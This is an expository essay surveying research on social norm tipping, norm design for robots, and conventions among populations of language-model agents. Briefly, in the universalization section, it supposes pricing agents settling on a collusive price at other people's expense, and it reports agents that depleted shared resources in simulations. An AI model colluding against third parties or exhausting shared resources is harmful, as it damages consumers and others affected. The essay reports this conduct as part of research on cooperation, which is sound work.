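Experiments can show what happens as a minority grows, which is hard to observe in villages. Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues published one in 2018, with 194 participants in ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, two members saw the same photograph of a face and each proposed a name. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. After a group settled on a name, the researchers introduced a minority of confederates who always used a different one. Minorities below about 25% of the group failed to change the name, while those of 25% or slightly more succeeded.

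A committed quarter of a group can change the norm even when each of the other members does best by matching the majority. Suppose ordinary members use whichever name they heard more often in their last five encounters. If 25% of the group always use the new name, about 10% of ordinary members will have heard it at least three times in five, just by chance. They start using it, which raises its share to 33%. At that level, about 20% of ordinary members have heard it often enough to use it, and the share keeps rising until nearly everyone does. If only 15% always use the new name, its share stalls at about 20%.

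The 25% figure therefore depends on people's memories and on what they lose by failing to match. It also comes from an unusually easy case, because neither name was better and no one was attached to the old one. The confederates could keep failing to match indefinitely, whereas a real reformer who loses something with each mismatch may give up before the norm changes.

In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler had groups of 20 choose between two actions. Members lost money when they failed to match their partners. At first they preferred the established action, but their preferences gradually shifted until the group would have been better off with the other one. There were no confederates, so someone in the group had to bear the cost of switching first.

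In these groups, the tipping point varied with the penalty for not matching others and with how much people gained from the new action. A model based on these two factors correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the harmful norm in 96% of cases. Many groups kept it. When members could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high and trapped themselves in the harmful norm. Helping members reach a common understanding of the benefits of change enabled most groups to switch. The people who switched first tended to dislike conformity and to be more willing to take risks.

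This is direct evidence against the argument from survival. The groups were small, they played repeatedly and their members had a strong incentive to find the better norm, yet many kept a bad one. The result also suggests that a norm's survival is evidence of the penalties for breaking it, whether or not it is also evidence of the norm's value.

### Sweden changes sides

On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. Its neighbours already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking dangerous. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters had rejected the change, but parliament approved it in 1963 and the government prepared for four years. In the early hours on the day of the change, most traffic had to stay off the roads. At 4:50 a.m., all remaining vehicles had to stop, move carefully to the other side and wait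 there until 5:00.

A minority could not have brought about the switch to driving on the right by starting early. The tipping point for drivers is one half, and anyone who switches before then risks a head-on collision. The government solved the problem by giving everyone the same signal and making sure everyone knew the others had received it. By five past five, a driver who had voted against the change had as much reason as anyone to keep right. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove more carefully, and later returned to their usual level.

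Few norms are so easy for a government to switch. Everyone can see which side of the road a car is on, and drivers had no reason to cheat after the change. A government that bans genital cutting can announce a date just as clearly, but a family can't see whether others have complied, and some families will continue in secret because they believe in the practice. Another difficulty, according to Muldoon, is that when a state reduces its own coercion, informal norms can become coercive instead, in ways that are harder to remove. But a state needs a justification for redesigning such norms, and he suggests that it should favour public deliberation.

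### Whether a norm should be easy to replace

Whatever makes it easy for a group to leave a bad norm may also make it easy to leave a good one, so being easy to replace may not be an advantage in a norm, even though bad norms are so persistent. Centola's confederates would presumably have done just as well promoting a worse name.

Suppose a group that follows the worse of two norms has a 20% chance each year of moving to the better one and, once there, a 5% chance each year of slipping back. In the long run, it follows the better norm 80% of the time. If change becomes twice as easy in both directions, so that the chances are 40% and 10%, the figure is still 80%, but the group switches twice as often and loses something in each transition.

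The answer is different if circumstances change. Suppose there is also a 10% chance at the end of each year that the two norms swap places, so that the better one becomes the worse. With the original chances of 20% for a switch to the better norm and 5% for a switch to the worse, the group begins a year with the better norm 65% of the time. Doubling both chances raises this to 70%. Norms that are easier to replace therefore help the group when circumstances change, but only if switches to the better norm are more likely than switches to the worse. If the two were equally likely, the group would follow the better norm half the time, however quickly it switched.

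A group gains more from widening the gap between its chances of moving to a better norm and to a worse one than from raising both chances. Seeing how other groups live helps people copy what works if the results are visible. Discussing the benefits of a change in public, as Andreoni's groups could, helps a good proposal more than a bad one if people judge benefits more accurately than they would by guessing. Weaker penalties for dissent make it easier to move to either a better or a worse norm, so they help most when members can already tell which is better.

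## Designing norms for artificial agents

Human groups mostly inherit their norms, and anyone who wants to replace a bad one has to persuade others to change too. Someone who programs a group of robots can give them all a new norm at once, much as the Swedish government did with its drivers. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have therefore asked which norms a designer should choose. Computers can't work with vague terms like "better" and "more reliably", so researchers had to define them exactly, and they chose very different definitions.

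### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, imagined a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each with its own programmer. A single person could plan every robot's movements, but would have to start again whenever a robot joined or left. The robots could negotiate whenever two were about to collide, but in a busy building they might spend nearly all their time negotiating. A social law is a compromise between these extremes. It forbids some actions in advance, such as moving along the left side of a path, and leaves the rest to the programmers.

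They tested the idea on a grid of n rows and n columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. Robots move one square at a time towards their assigned destinations, and two robots collide if they enter the same square. The first law sends every robot along one winding route that visits every square and returns to its start. The robots never collide, even if they can't see each other, because they all keep moving at the same speed. But a robot that needs the square just behind it has to go all the way round, which takes 999,999 moves on a grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

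The second law resembles a town's one-way system. Main routes divide the grid into blocks, neighbouring routes run in opposite directions, and the first robot to reach a junction has right of way. Robots must be able to see the squares next to them, and a more complicated rule controls movement inside each block. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take t moves on an empty grid takes about t + 2n units of time. A trip of 1,000 moves on the large grid therefore takes about three times as long as it would on an empty one.

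Much of that delay is waiting, which robots can do with their engines off, so long trips use hardly any extra energy. Shoham and Tennenholtz also describe a third law without the long waits. If the first move after a stop takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary move, a trip under this law takes only about 1.5 times as long as it would if the robot were alone. They note that the most energy-efficient law need not be the fastest. So even for identical robots, the better law depends on how the designer weighs time against energy.

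Under their general definition, a law is useful if each agent can get from any important state to any other by a lawful plan, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A law can fail by restricting so little that other agents can block every plan, or so much that an agent has no lawful plan left. For example, a ban on all movement would prevent every collision but also keep robots from reaching their destinations.

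Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is, in general, NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check whether a proposed law is useful, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. A designer who must forbid or allow each of 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ possible laws to choose from. The designer has to find the law only once, which makes the difficulty less serious. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identified special cases that a computer can solve quickly, and a person can see without any search that keeping right is useful.

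This approach requires the strictest form of reliability, because a useful law guarantees that every agent can reach its goals whatever the others do within the law. But the guarantee assumes that every agent obeys, and an agent may gain by disobeying. For example, a robot that pushes in at a junction saves time if the other robot brakes. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that the theory had neglected stability, and that when agents have different designers, some laws may be irrational to obey. *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ågotnes, 2012) describes the obvious remedy of designing the law so that compliance is in everyone's interests. The designer then needs to model each agent's preferences as well as its abilities.

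### Choosing between useful laws

A designer may find several useful laws. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, proposed two criteria for choosing among them, minimality and simplicity. One of their examples is a circular track with stations, on which each robot can step forward, step back or stay where it is. Under the first law, every robot steps forward all the time. This prevents collisions, but on a track with 20 stations, a robot that has just passed its destination needs 19 more moves to reach it. The second law has two rules:

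1. A robot may not stay still if another robot is at the station directly behind it.
2. A robot may step back only if the two stations behind it are both free.

Under these rules, a robot with another directly behind it must move forward, which clears its station in case the other one advances. If the other robot is two stations behind, the robot in front must not move back, so the two can't both enter the station between them. Otherwise, a robot may take any action.

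A useful law is minimal if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that the second law is minimal. Giving the robots any more freedom would allow a collision unless the law restricted them in some other way. The same law with "forward" and "back" exchanged must also be minimal, so more than one law can meet this criterion.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz value minimality because it lets agents adapt to changes the designer didn't foresee. If robots later have to stop at stations to load, the second law usually allows it, but the first never does. A law with fewer restrictions may also be easier to enforce.

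A law is simpler when agents need fewer capabilities to follow it. Robots without sensors can follow the first law on the circular track, but the second requires robots that can see two stations back. A designer who wants to use cheaper robots may therefore have to restrict their actions more, although Fitoussi and Tennenholtz show that some laws are both minimal and simple. Minimal laws are also hard to compute. Even deciding whether a useful law would stay useful without one particular prohibition is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

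Neither criterion depends on how the agents share the gains. A law that always gave Adam's robot priority over Berta's could be both minimal and simple, as long as Berta's robot eventually reached its destination.

### Letting norms compete

Social laws require a designer who knows in advance how agents will interfere with each other. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) built a program that learns this by observing agents and then searches for norms that the agents would choose to keep. They tested it on simulated cars at a junction. The program repeats three steps.

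1. It waits for a collision, records what the cars could see just before it, and treats that situation as a game. It then creates one norm for each combination of prohibitions that might prevent the collision.
2. It gives different norms to different cars and records how well each norm does whenever the same situation comes up.
3. It increases the share of cars that follow norms with above-average results and reduces the share that follow the others.

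The program stops when the shares have stayed the same for 30 rounds. If all the cars then follow the same norms, Morales and colleagues call those norms evolutionarily stable, meaning a car would gain nothing by switching.

Suppose two cars, one on the left and one on the right, are about to enter the same square. A car gets a payoff of 1 if it moves on safely, 0.7 if it stops and 0 if it crashes.

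| | Right car goes | Right car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Left car goes | 0, 0 | 1, 0.7 |
| Left car stops | 0.7, 1 | 0.7, 0.7 |

The program creates four norms for this game: never give way, give way to the right, give way to the left, and always give way. To see how norms spread, suppose that half the cars never give way and the other half give way to the right. A car that never gives way succeeds only when it is on the right and meets a car that gives way. This happens in a quarter of its encounters, so it averages 0.25. A car that gives way to the right gets 0.7 whenever it is on the left. When it is on the right, it gets 1 half the time and crashes the other half, so it averages 0.6 overall.

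The average across all cars is 0.425. Each norm's share then changes in proportion to how far its score is from that average, so the share of cars giving way to the right becomes

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.425) = 0.5875.

Over 1,000 simulations, the program identified 64 different games and took an average of 54 rounds to settle. When only one car had to stop, the cars settled on giving way to the right 49% of the time and to the left 51% of the time, as expected when two conventions are equally good. When a wreck ahead meant both cars had to stop, they always learned to stop. Cars following another car usually learned to keep a safe distance, but in some simulations they risked not doing so, because the car in front did not always stop.

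Morales and colleagues then ran 100 simulations in which every car started with a set of norms the program had found. They kept adding cars with other norms, but the original set prevailed every time. This result may overstate how stable the norms are. The published formula for a norm's score in effect multiplies its average payoff by its share of the population, which favours norms that are already common. This makes no difference in the example above, where the two norms have equal shares. But suppose that 90% of cars never give way and 10% give way to the right. The cars that give way average a payoff of 0.4 and the others only 0.05, yet their norms score 0.08 and 0.09 respectively, so the worse norm would spread. If the simulations used the formula as published, the added norms were at a disadvantage however good they were.

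The program's results also depend heavily on the payoffs. When stopping was worth 0, no better than crashing, cars settled on never giving way and avoided no collisions. When it was worth 0.7 or 0.8, they avoided up to 93% of collisions. When it was worth 1, as much as moving on, every car gave way to every other and traffic stopped permanently. This didn't lower the cars' payoffs, but a norm that stops all traffic is a bad one for a junction.

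This method uses the agents' own payoffs to optimise stability, not the group's total payoff or any other welfare function. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that it can't produce norms for a goal the agents don't share, and suggest adding sanctions. It can also fail when agents do share a goal. In the original stag hunt described earlier, a group that started evenly divided would settle on hunting hare, and the program would correctly classify this norm as stable.

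### Cooperative agents that fail to cooperate

The cars all received their norms from one program, but agents that meet in a market or on a road may come from rival companies. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows that such agents can fail to cooperate even if each company has trained its own agents to be cooperative. In one of the paper's games, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

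| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the first player's designer trained it to maximise the sum of payoffs. It chooses Bach, where the sum is 5, over Stravinsky, where it is 4. The second player's designer trained it to maximise the lowest payoff, so it chooses Stravinsky, where the lowest payoff is 2 rather than 1. Both get 0 because they chose different concerts, although neither is selfish and each would have done well with a partner trained the same way. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. A third designer might prefer the Nash product, which multiplies the two payoffs. It is 4 for either concert but 4.5 for a coin toss between them, since the players then average 3 and 1.5.

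If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), tossing a fair coin would be optimal under every impartial welfare function. Separately trained agents are therefore most likely to disagree in asymmetric games, where the best outcome depends on which reasonable standard they use.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents on four repeated games. Two, a prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins, had one obvious way to cooperate. The other two, the concert game and a second coin game, had several, which favoured different players. Some agents took into account, as they learned, how their actions would affect the other agent's learning. Others learned to cooperate according to a chosen welfare function and to punish any cheating they detected.

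Agents from separate training runs usually cooperated in the first two games. In the other two, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. In the second coin game, some agents classified a partner's attempts to share more equally as cheating and punished them.

The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, a strategy that can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. In the version that Stastny and colleagues tested, an agent starts with one welfare function from a list of those it accepts. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes only behaviour that it still classifies as cheating. In the concert game, agents then failed to coordinate only if their lists had nothing in common.

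But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If it accepts either standard and its partner accepts only one, it will end up following the partner's. We can model how flexible to make each agent as a game between the two designers. In the table, we assume that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, and we ignore what they lose before they settle.

| | Second agent is flexible | Second agent insists on the highest minimum |
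|---|---|---|
| First agent is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| First agent insists on the highest sum | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Designers choosing whether to make their agents flexible face a version of the game of chicken. Each does best with an inflexible agent if the other's is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is not. So flexibility can turn a disagreement between agents into one between their designers. Stastny and colleagues describe a trade-off between making cooperation robust and avoiding exploitation, and suggest that future agents might discuss which principles to use. They also assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs, but rival companies have reasons to misrepresent them.

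Norm-adaptive policies therefore improve the chance of reaching some efficient equilibrium, but without regard to which one it is or who gains most from it.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to a robot arm that shares a table with a person. The robot's program computes several equilibria, such as "robot reaches first" and "person reaches first". It weights each by a norm that favours whoever can finish soonest, then multiplies that weight by another based on how the person has behaved so far. Suppose the norm gives weights of 0.7 to the robot going first and 0.3 to the person going first. If the person keeps pushing ahead, the behaviour weights might be 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.14 and 0.24, so the robot waits.

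In tests with simulated partners that were selfish, defensive or norm-following, this robot had fewer than half as many collisions as the best alternative and finished sooner. Because it is flexible, however, a selfish partner tends to go first. This may be acceptable on a shared table, but it could be a serious disadvantage in a negotiation.

### The value of pointless rules

Bansal's robot could learn about its partner by watching one person's movements. An agent that joins a large group has the harder task of learning what the group will enforce. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) describes open communities where visiting agents receive no list of norms and have to detect them. Detecting them may take a long time if people seldom break the rules that matter most.

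Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield suggested in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019) that "silly" rules can help. These are rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as many rules about dress. When someone breaks one, onlookers can see whether others object, and so learn something about whether the group would enforce its important rules.

Suppose a newcomer thinks a group is equally likely to be strict, punishing 90% of breaches, or lax, punishing 30%. Trading with its members is worth 1 if the group is strict and −2 if it is lax, because members of a lax group often cheat. The newcomer should trade only if the chance that the group is strict is above two-thirds. Seeing one breach punished raises that chance from 50% to 75%, which is enough, while seeing one go unpunished lowers it to 12.5%. If members break the important rule once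 a year, the newcomer may have to wait a year for this evidence, but it should take about a month if they also break a silly rule once a month.

Silly rules therefore help newcomers tell which groups to trust and which to avoid. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield found that such rules made a system of norms more robust and more adaptable when something shook members' confidence in it. The argument holds only if people who enforce the silly rule are likely to enforce the important one too. If a group punished bad dress but tolerated theft, its dress code would mislead newcomers.

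Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) reported another benefit in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents learned by trial and error to gather berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting the illness with the berry. In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo. Eating it left a visible mark, and other agents could punish anyone who had the mark. Because punishment came sooner than illness, agents in these groups became better at avoiding the poison.

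In a third set of groups, a harmless berry was also taboo. This gave agents another way to get punished and no direct benefit, yet these groups did better overall. More breaches gave agents more practice at punishing, so they learned to enforce the rules sooner, and agents began to comply once others were enforcing them. The result depends partly on agents being rewarded for punishing those with a mark, whereas human punishers often bear a cost. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) points out that among AI agents, who bears this cost depends on how people design them.

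A rule can look worthless by itself but improve the system of rules it belongs to. We would probably abolish the harmless-berry taboo, for example, if we looked at it alone. Suppose a group's important norm leads to an equilibrium worth 3 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to an equilibrium worth 1, for an average of 2.2. A dress code lowers everyone's payoff by 0.1 but raises that probability to 0.8. The average is then 2.6 − 0.1 = 2.5, so dropping the dress code would leave the group worse off. In the expression for a norm's value, N should therefore sometimes stand for a whole set of rules.

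People could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any custom, including harmful ones such as foot-binding. The case for a silly rule is strong only if the rule imposes little burden and no less burdensome alternative would do the same job. Designers of artificial agents will often have alternatives, such as publishing a record of past sanctions or training agents to enforce the important rule directly. Silly rules speed up learning about enforcement, but this does not show that the rules a group enforces are good.

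### Asking what would happen if everybody did it

Agents could also judge a possible action or rule for themselves before a group has a norm about it. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) studied how people use the question "What if everybody did that?" In one story, a new kind of hook lets people catch more fish, but the fish will die out if too many people use it. Participants thought it less acceptable for one person to use the hook when many others also wanted to, even though one person's use would do no harm. Levine and colleagues found a similar pattern in children.

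In this model, "everybody" means everybody who would want to do the same thing. This avoids a familiar objection to asking what would happen if everybody did something. If everybody became a dentist, nobody would grow food, but few people want to be dentists, so becoming one is acceptable. Suppose a lake can support five users of the new hook. Using the hook is acceptable if three people want to use it, but not if twelve do.

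In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave language models a similar problem in a simulation called GovSim. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk to one another. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each catches 15, the remaining 25 grow back to only 50, which is too little for each to catch 15 again. Catching 10 tons a month gives each agent 120 tons over twelve months, while emptying the lake in the first month gives each 20.

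Most of the models destroyed the shared resource, and even the best one preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was important to the successful runs. Agents also did significantly better when the researchers told them that the shared stock would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount.

This result is weaker evidence for universalization than it first appears, because the prompt included both the question of what would happen if everyone did the same and the answer, down to the number of tons. That answer would also help an agent whose only problem was arithmetic. A better test would compare agents that received the question without the number to agents that received only the number.

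Under universalization, an agent judges an action by what would happen if everyone concerned took it, whether or not they will. In the stag hunt, an agent using this test would hunt stag even when too few others do for the hunt to succeed. In the game of chicken, all agents using it would yield, although each could then gain by not yielding. In the driving game, keeping left and keeping right both pass the test, so agents would still need a convention to choose between them. The test is therefore most useful for proposing a norm that the group then stabilizes by other means, such as sanctions.

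Later work treats universalization as one method among several. In *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the people affected would reach if they could negotiate properly. Real negotiation is often too slow, so an AI system would use quicker methods and spend more effort on decisions that need it. An agent could then negotiate in the concert game, where universalization gives no reason to prefer Bach or Stravinsky.

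Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, now lead the project that the Centre for Human Progress describes. They plan to measure how reliably current agents reason about rules and agreements, and to test in realistic simulations which human mechanisms help agents cooperate. The project's page reports no findings, but it cites a 2026 study by Tennant and colleagues in which four leading models changed up to 22% of their moral judgments when the same considerations came in a different order. If order also affects how agents judge what would happen if everybody did something, two copies of the same model could reach different answers about the same lake.

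The project will judge the norms that agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness. Agents may cooperate at other people's expense. In the market described earlier, two pricing agents might ask what would happen if every firm charged 6. They would approve of that price if they counted only the firms' gains and losses, but would reject it if they added up everyone's.

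## Which norms populations of language-model agents settle on

Those two pricing agents were hypothetical, but researchers have tested real language-model agents in pricing games, public-goods games and several others. A language-model agent is a program that describes its situation to a model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini and carries out the action in the model's reply. Experimenters can run hundreds of these agents overnight, change one rule and run them again, which they can't do with real villages.

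Some of the experiments measure how good the outcome is for the group, and others measure how reliably the group reaches it. A few test only whether the agents behave like people.

### Agreeing on a name

The simplest experiments use the naming game, the matching task that Centola's team gave human volunteers. Paired agents each pick a name from a fixed list and score if their choices match, without seeing the rest of the group's choices. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed that groups of language-model agents can settle on a single name, and that a committed minority can later replace it.

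They also found that a group may come to favour a particular name even when its members show no preference individually. Suppose, for example, that agents start by choosing equally between names A and B, so their first choices reveal no bias. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches to B 40% of the time, and one that said B switches to A 60% of the time. The share saying A rises from 50% to 55% after one round of meetings and keeps rising until everyone says it.

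Agreement may also depend on group size. De Marzo and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* in 2026 that agents fail to reach consensus in groups above a certain size. They tested older models, so the limits they measured may not hold for current ones.

Who meets whom also affects whether a population settles on a single norm. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks where each agent interacted with only three neighbours. The agents chose among ten letters and could remember their last two, five or ten encounters. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Over 432 runs, centralised networks, in which clusters of neighbours have few links to the rest, ended with more competing letters than decentralised ones. A longer memory made decentralised networks settle more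 slowly and centralised ones settle faster, but the agents in centralised networks remained divided between letters.

Such a split can be an equilibrium. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the agents mostly chose the best response to what their partners had recently done. Suppose the 16 agents form two camps of eight, joined by four links between eight different agents. An agent with two neighbours in its own camp and one in the other averages (100 + 100 − 50)/3 = 50 points. If it switched to the other camp's letter, it would average 0, so it doesn't switch. The group averages 75 points instead of 100, and only the eight linking agents score below 100. In the experiment, too, agents that bridged different parts of a network did worse, while those in tight clusters coordinated more successfully.

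### Why agreement says little about welfare

All these experiments measure reliability but can't compare the quality of conventions, because every name or letter is worth the same. In the expression for a norm's value, W(e) is the same for every equilibrium in which the whole group agrees, so a norm can improve the result only by making agreement more likely or quicker.

Suppose instead that agreeing on one particular letter of the ten earned 200 points and agreeing on any other earned 100. A group that always agreed on a 100-point letter would coordinate perfectly but earn only half the points it could have. A collective bias would then matter a great deal, since it could lead the group to a 100-point letter every time. Such a bias also matters a great deal when a convention decides whose request comes first, as with the law that gave Adam's robot priority over Berta's.

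### Whether the group formed the convention

Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of the human naming-game experiments. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that the published results could therefore come from models reproducing those experiments. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli published a reply, but settling the dispute still required a test.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small models that anyone can download. Groups of 24 agents chose among ten names and remembered their last five encounters. With ten of the twelve models, the groups usually agreed on a name. With five of these, the agents had no disagreement to negotiate, because both agents chose the first name in the list in every one of the first twenty meetings. Agents choosing at random would do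 this about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the names in its own random order. Groups using those five models still agreed on a single name, but took between 75 and 129 meetings instead of 50, the earliest the test could detect. Another model reached agreement in only two runs out of three. Copies of a model evidently share a preference for certain names, and the order of the list had hidden how the agents adjusted to one another. The groups still agreed much faster than simple simulated agents with no such preferences, which typically needed about 2,000 meetings.

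For Lewis, a convention requires only that people share expectations, wherever those come from. But their source affects how reliably a group agrees. When copies of one model start with the same favourite, they agree quickly. If half the group ran on a second model with a different favourite, the agents would start out divided, and an experiment with copies can't show what would happen then. Copies don't always share a favourite, however. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert checked 2,000 first choices and found no clear preference among the ten letters available.

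Changing the payoffs of a familiar game is a better test of whether models are recalling familiar behavior. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and if the other refuses, both normally get nothing. People often refuse offers below about a third. In Bin Tareaf's version, the responder received 40 points for refusing, so it should have refused any lower offer. Of the twelve models, only the one trained specifically for reasoning did so consistently. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the human norm rather than the new payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points.

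Qwen3-32B also played a repeated game in which cooperating always scored more points than defecting. It cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting in the last round makes sense in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where nobody can retaliate afterward, but here it only lost points. A norm recalled from training data can therefore be like a custom that has outlived its purpose, except that it may never have had one in the agents' own situation.

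### Agents that behave differently from people

Bin Tareaf also compared agents with people in a public-goods game. Four players each received 20 points a round and decided how many to put into a project that returned 0.4 points to each player for every point contributed. People typically contribute about half their points at the start and around 15% by the end. Eight of the eleven models started near the human level, but none was near it in the tenth round. By then, contributions had risen in seven models, stayed the same in three and fallen in one.

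These agents are poor substitutes for human participants, but a group can behave unlike people and still be better off. If the members contribute a share f of their points, each earns 20 + 12f on average. Agents running on Google's Gemma 2 contributed 99% in the last round, so they earned about 31.9 points each, compared with 21.8 in a typical human group.

Punishment worked less well for agents than it does for people. When agents could pay 1 point to take 3 from another member, contributions in the final round fell in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. The typical agent spent 2.5 points a round on punishment. Including the targets' losses, this lowered payoffs by 10 points per member, nearly as much as the 12 points full cooperation would have added. Contributions also tended to fall more in models that punished more. Adopting punishment because it works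 for people would have left many of these groups worse off.

Small changes in wording could also change the results. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-3 agreed on a name in 90% of runs when each agent's character was described in a sentence, but never when it was described in a table. Only 8 of 71 changes in presentation had a significant effect, but about half of the changes in content did, such as giving agents a selfish character or asking them to reason step by step. An estimate of how reliably agents reach an equilibrium may therefore hold only for the prompt that produced it. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and larger models may be less sensitive to these changes.

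### Matching behaviour and norms

When everyone in a group contributes 8 tokens out of 10, the group may have a norm of contributing. Its members may also just be copying one another, or each may have worked out that contributing is in their interest because the others will respond in kind. These cases can look identical until something disturbs the group. On Bicchieri's account, the group has a norm only if members also expect others to contribute and believe that others think they should.

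In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve agents, all copies of one small, older model such as GPT-4o mini, play a public-goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each agent had 10 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 before dividing them equally. After each round, every agent privately reported what it thought members typically contributed and what contribution it thought was socially acceptable. The next round's prompt included these answers.

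Asking agents about their expectations raised average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens, depending on the model. Since each token contributed gains the group 0.6 tokens, the group gained about 0.35 to 0.83 tokens per member per round. When agents were already being asked about expectations, letting them talk before contributing or choose groups based on past conduct had no consistent further effect on contributions, but discussion did bring their expectations closer together. By the last rounds, agents agreed more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable.

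The expectations agents reported also helped predict what they did next. On average, an agent raised its next contribution by about 0.21 tokens for each token it fell short of what it had reported as acceptable, and by 0.17 for each token it fell short of what it had reported as typical. For GPT-4o mini, however, what agents reported as acceptable had almost no effect on their contributions.

The experimenters then replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose idea of an acceptable contribution was half the group's. Contributions and reported standards both fell and then began to recover, with the standards recovering faster. Five rounds after the newcomers arrived, the gap between them and the others had almost disappeared in groups that had already played 20 rounds, but some of it remained in groups that had played only ten. A pattern that had lasted longer therefore survived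 disruption better, which could not be seen by measuring contributions in an undisturbed group.

This suggests that expectations help to sustain cooperation among agents, but part of the evidence has a simpler explanation. An agent whose prompt contains the number it gave last time may just be staying consistent with it. The question about acceptable contributions also differs from Bicchieri's normative expectation, which concerns what other people think one ought to do. A more direct test would be to show agents a group that contributes 4 tokens and tell them that its members approve of contributing 8, then do the reverse with another group. If agents followed approval as well as behaviour, it would be more reasonable to say that they had a norm.

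### When users copy whoever earns most

In real use, people choose which model to run and what to tell it, and may imitate others who seem to be doing well. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies for three games, half under cooperative instructions such as "altruistic" and half under selfish ones such as "opportunistic", then turned each strategy into code. Running the code needs no further calls to the model, so the groups could have as many as 256 members.

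One game was a public-goods game. In another, the collective-risk game, every member received 2 if at least half the group gave up 1 to prevent a disaster. In the last, members harvested a resource that regrew unless they took too much. Willis and colleagues scored each group by its total payoff, from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest. This is a utilitarian measure of quality, so it ignores how members share the total.

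Welfare fell as more agents were given selfish instructions. In the public-goods game, groups of Gemini agents did fairly well even when every member had selfish instructions, but groups of Claude or GPT agents collapsed when the share with cooperative instructions fell to about 40%. More cooperation wasn't always better. In the collective-risk game, total welfare is highest when exactly half the members contribute, and agents with cooperative instructions contributed too often.

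Willis and colleagues studied imitation by simulating 512 users who repeatedly compared their earnings with those of another user chosen at random. The more the other user had earned relative to them, the more likely they were to copy that user's choice of model and instructions. The table shows the average result near the end of 2,000 generations.

| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Users with cooperative instructions | Welfare in groups of 64 | Users with cooperative instructions |
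|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Group size matters so much in the public-goods game because a contributor loses more in a larger group. A member who contributes 1 produces 2, which the group splits equally. In a group of four, the contributor gets back 0.5 and loses 0.5. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back about 0.03 and loses about 0.97. The group's net gain from each contribution is 1 in both cases.

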